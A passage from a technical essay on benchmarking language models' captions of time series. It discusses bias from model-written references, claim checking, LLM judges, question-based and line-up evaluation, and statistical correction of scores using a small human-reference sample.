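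*A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (Imajo, Hirano and colleagues, 2025) supports the use of model-written references. Three large Japanese language models wrote short answers to 50 questions, such as "What is renewable energy?", and the team filtered these down to 1,000 reference answers per question. The scores mostly measure how closely a candidate's character sequences match those in the reference answers. When the references came from only one of the three models, the scores still correlated above 0.999 with those from the alternative reference sets.

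This is a weaker argument for several oracles than it seems. If one writer gives practically the same scores as three, the second and third added almost nothing. Having 1,000 answers per question instead of one probably did more, since a candidate can then match any common phrasing of the answer. The writers also had little room to show their own habits, because the prompt gave them 20 human-written examples to imitate in style and length, and a short factual answer leaves less choice of content than a caption does. For captions, the result suggests asking each oracle for many captions of the same series as well as using more oracles.

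Imajo and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than the three models that wrote the references, which counts against a strict form of the ceiling argument. Sampling settings may explain part of their lead. The team ran commercial API models at temperature 0, which produces a model's most probable text, and downloadable models at temperature 1, which adds randomness. The most probable text will tend to contain more of the common sequences that this benchmark rewards.

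### Checking claims against the series

Scoring captions without references keeps all three of the oracle's traits from affecting the scores. CaTS-Bench already does this for four statistics, but captions also make claims about trends, turning points and comparisons. For example, a program could use the nine truck counts at Del Bonita to verify both claims in "traffic peaked in July and ended lower than it began".

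Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, applied a broader check to the explanations that two specialised models gave for their answers. They split the explanations into single claims about the series, and GPT-5.6 Sol marked each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. About half the claims were supported (49.4% and 50.1% for the two models), but only 2.1% and 11.2% of whole explanations passed a strict standard. Both models are much smaller than the leading general models, so these rates are a poor guide to the accuracy of Gemini's captions, but the same procedure would work on captions.

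One explanation correctly gave the amplitudes of two series as 14 and 7.29, then concluded that the second was larger. A check limited to numbers would pass it, so the checker must also test comparisons. Some comparisons, such as the finetuned Idefics 2 caption's false claim about the global death rate, can be checked only with outside data.

Checks of this kind also need a measure of omissions, such as CaTS-Bench's attempt rates. In the demography domain, QwenVL stated a mean for 76 of 120 series and got 72 right, which is 95% of its stated means but only 60% of the series. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the model with the second-highest precision made recognizable numerical claims in only 525 of 2,000 captions, while the leader made them in 1,999.

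Measuring omissions requires a list of what a caption should contain, and whoever writes that list is again selecting content. Two papers use lists that don't depend on what an oracle mentioned. *Decoupling Perception from Description* uses the properties requested in its prompt, which is fair to the candidates because they all received that prompt. *TimeThink* (2026) uses a language model to extract the trend, seasonality, noise and local events from each description, and compares them with known values.

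### Whether a language model can do the checking

In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as checkers. The researchers generated 500 artificial series with known features, such as a spike or a change in volatility. For each series, a program wrote one correct explanation, one with slightly wrong numbers and one that was plainly false. The models had to pick the best of the three and, in a separate test, label each explanation on its own.

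| Model | Wrote a correct explanation | Picked the best of three | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models judge explanations much more reliably than they write them. The comparison is uneven, because random guessing would get a third of the judgments right but almost none of the written explanations. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse than chance at labelling explanations, and Claude 3 Haiku did barely better than chance. Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 4 31B showed real ability, and newer models would probably do better.

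Their success may also depend partly on style. The false explanations were deliberately wordy and hedged, while the correct ones followed a plain template, so a judge could have done fairly well without looking at the numbers. Checking the data is supposed to avoid this problem. The labels are also sometimes stricter than CaTS-Bench. The program changed each number in the "slightly wrong" explanations by a random amount of up to 15% in either direction, so about a third of the changes were under 5%, and CaTS-Bench would accept those numbers as correct.

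CaTS-Bench uses a language model to extract the claims and a program to test them, which is safer for arithmetic than relying on a judge. A judge is still useful for statements that are hard to formalize, such as "a slow and uneven recovery", as long as people verify a sample of its decisions.

### Answering questions from the caption

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests what a reader can learn from a caption. A language model answers multiple-choice questions about an image using only its caption. The benchmark has 33,027 questions on 657 images. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. For most questions the model can also reply that the caption doesn't contain the answer, which scores 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of ordinary options. With four options this is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 expected from guessing, so a caption that omits a detail does better than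 one that misstates it.

Some questions can be answered without the caption. Yang and colleagues had a language model try each question ten times with no image or caption, and dropped the questions it answered clearly better than chance. Time series questions need the same filter. When Chen and colleagues removed the series from a set of pattern recognition questions, one system's accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 59.2%, and another's rose from 58.4% to 58.9%.

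In these benchmarks, the question writer chooses which content counts, instead of the oracle. For CaptionQA, GPT-5 drafted lists of the information that users in each field might need, human experts revised them, and three OpenAI models wrote the questions. A caption gets no credit for a fact that no question covers. Still, the experts started from possible uses of an image, which is a better basis for choosing content than what one caption included.

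A version that takes less work turns an existing reference into questions, which removes the influence of wording but keeps the reference's content and errors. Cheng and colleagues tested such a metric, VDC-Score, on detailed image captions with human-written references. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.890 with the human ranking, compared with 0.785 for METEOR. It was slightly worse than METEOR at predicting which of two individual captions people preferred, so its advantage was that it was less biased for or against particular models.

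Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) say in *LineupRL* that question writing is harder for time series because current models understand series too poorly to write good questions and correct answers. That is a reasonable worry for open-ended questions, but a program can produce both the question and the answer for simple ones, such as which month had the fewest trucks.

### Picking the series out of a line-up

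Zhang and colleagues propose a different test, in which a language model reads a caption and picks the series it describes from four candidates printed as numbers. The three wrong series are real ones of the same length with similar means, standard deviations, minima and maxima. The model answers four times, with the right series in each position once, to cancel any preference for a position. Guessing would score 25%. On CaTS-Bench, the model picked the right series 80.3% of the time from captions by Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 75.1% of the time from captions by the 3-billion-parameter version.

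The choice of wrong options can make a test much easier. Zhang and colleagues found that when they made the wrong options by shuffling, reversing or cutting up the right series, the model picked the right one 72.5% of the time without reading the caption. CaTS-Bench's own matching questions use shuffling, reversal and added noise. Zhou and colleagues removed questions that one model answered correctly, which may have filtered out the easiest cases, but running the test without captions would measure how often models can still find the right series. *BEDTime* (2025), which asks models whether a description fits a series, makes the task easier in another way by using the most dissimilar descriptions as its false examples.

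The line-up can also work in reverse. Given a series, the model has to find the caption written for it among captions that the same system wrote for similar series. Here the small Qwen model did better than the large one, with 72.1% against 64.3%, so the ranking of the two models depends on the direction. Finetuning the small model on the large model's captions lowered its score. By contrast, finetuning Idefics 2 on Gemini's captions sharply raised its BLEU, an overlap metric. The models and training data differ, but a line-up can evidently expose captions that have the right style and could describe almost any series.

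A line-up can miss a false statement if the rest of the caption still identifies the series. In the museum example, the numbers 20 and 40 might be enough to identify the right series even though the caption puts Wednesday's peak at 90. Line-ups therefore work better alongside a check of individual claims.

### Salience and readability

A caption that listed all nine truck counts would pass all these tests. Its claims would be true, it would answer most questions, and the series would be easy to identify. But it would be useless as a summary because it would leave the reader to work out what matters.

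*CapProbe* partly addresses this by reporting how much information an image caption conveys relative to its length. This measure penalizes padding but could favour a string of terse facts over readable prose. *Words Towards Explainability* rewards time series captions that help with later reasoning tasks, which comes closer to measuring usefulness, but only for the chosen tasks.

People don't fully agree about salience either. When Cheng and colleagues had different annotators repeat 400 comparisons of image captions, the annotators agreed 78% of the time. The team attributed the disagreements mainly to different views of which parts of the image deserved emphasis. A benchmark therefore needs several readers per caption, preferably with a stated purpose. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which neonatal intensive-care staff chose better treatments from written summaries than from graphs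 of the same data. Measuring decisions tests whether a caption gives its readers what they need, but it is expensive and the results may apply only to that kind of reader.

### Correcting the scores with a small human sample

A benchmark that keeps its synthetic references can use a smaller set of human ones to correct the average score. Let sᵢ be a candidate's score on series i against the synthetic reference, and hᵢ its score against the human one. With synthetic references for all N series and human references for a random sample of n,

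corrected score = (mean of sᵢ over all N) + (mean of hᵢ − sᵢ over the sample).

Suppose people had rewritten captions for only 200 of the 1,746 series. The top row below shows the published BLEU averages, and the sample figures are invented.

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic references, all series | 0.173 | 0.128 | 0.045 |
| Synthetic references, sample | 0.176 | 0.126 | 0.050 |
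| Human references, sample | 0.115 | 0.089 | 0.026 |
| Corrected score | 0.112 | 0.091 | 0.021 |

For Gemini, the correction is 0.115 − 0.176 = −0.061, which lowers 0.173 to 0.112. Its lead over GPT-4o falls by more than half. The true lead on all 1,746 human-rewritten references is 0.023.

The corrected score is unbiased as an estimate of the score on human references, however biased the synthetic ones are. Whether it is more precise than the 200 human references alone depends on the correlation ρ between hᵢ and sᵢ. If the two scores vary equally and N is very large, the simple correction helps only when ρ is above 0.5. Below that, it adds more noise than it removes. Multiplying the synthetic part by a suitable weight avoids the loss, and the n human references are then worth about

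n / (1 − ρ²)

human references without the correction. With ρ = 0.5, 200 references are worth 267. With ρ = 0.7 they are worth 392, and with ρ = 0.9 they are worth 1,053.

For a comparison of two models, the relevant ρ is the correlation, across series, between the two versions of their score difference. It may well be lower than the correlation for one model's scores, because some series are easy for every model, and this raises the single-model correlation but largely cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's.

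Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. In 2024, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on how much human labeling it can save in a related case, where a language model judges whether answers are correct. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The proof doesn't apply directly to BLEU scores, but there too the correction will probably save the least labeling for candidates that describe the data better than the oracle does.

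The correction would suit the COVID-19 domain of CaTS-Bench, which has 300 human-rewritten references and about 1,100 synthetic ones. With ρ = 0.7, the corrected score would be about as precise as one based on 470 human-rewritten references alone. Air quality has no human references, so correcting its scores would mean assuming that the gap is the same as in other domains. That is a poor assumption, because editing differs greatly between domains.

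The correction also treats the human-rewritten captions as the standard, so for road injuries, where the editors changed little, it would preserve any advantage the drafts gave the models that wrote them.

### Leaving the oracle out of the ranking

The easiest remedy is to exclude the oracle, and any model trained on its captions, from rankings based on references it wrote. CaTS-Bench lists finetuned models separately, but in its main results it ranks Gemini alongside the other proprietary models, even on the synthetic references.

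Excluding Gemini and the finetuned models removes the scores that are hardest to trust but does not correct the others. BLEU would still rank a different model first with each set of references. Exclusion also withholds information readers may want, since the oracle could be the best model available.

It would be more informative to mark these models and report their scores against references by other writers. Gemini and the six finetuned models should be marked when the references are Gemini's captions, and all the models whose families supplied drafts, including GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 Vision, should be marked when the references are the human-rewritten captions.

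Marks depend on knowing what a model was trained on. The CaTS-Bench captions are public, so a later model could learn from them without its developer noticing. A private test set with references from a different oracle would limit the benefit, because Gemini's phrasing would help the model little on that set.
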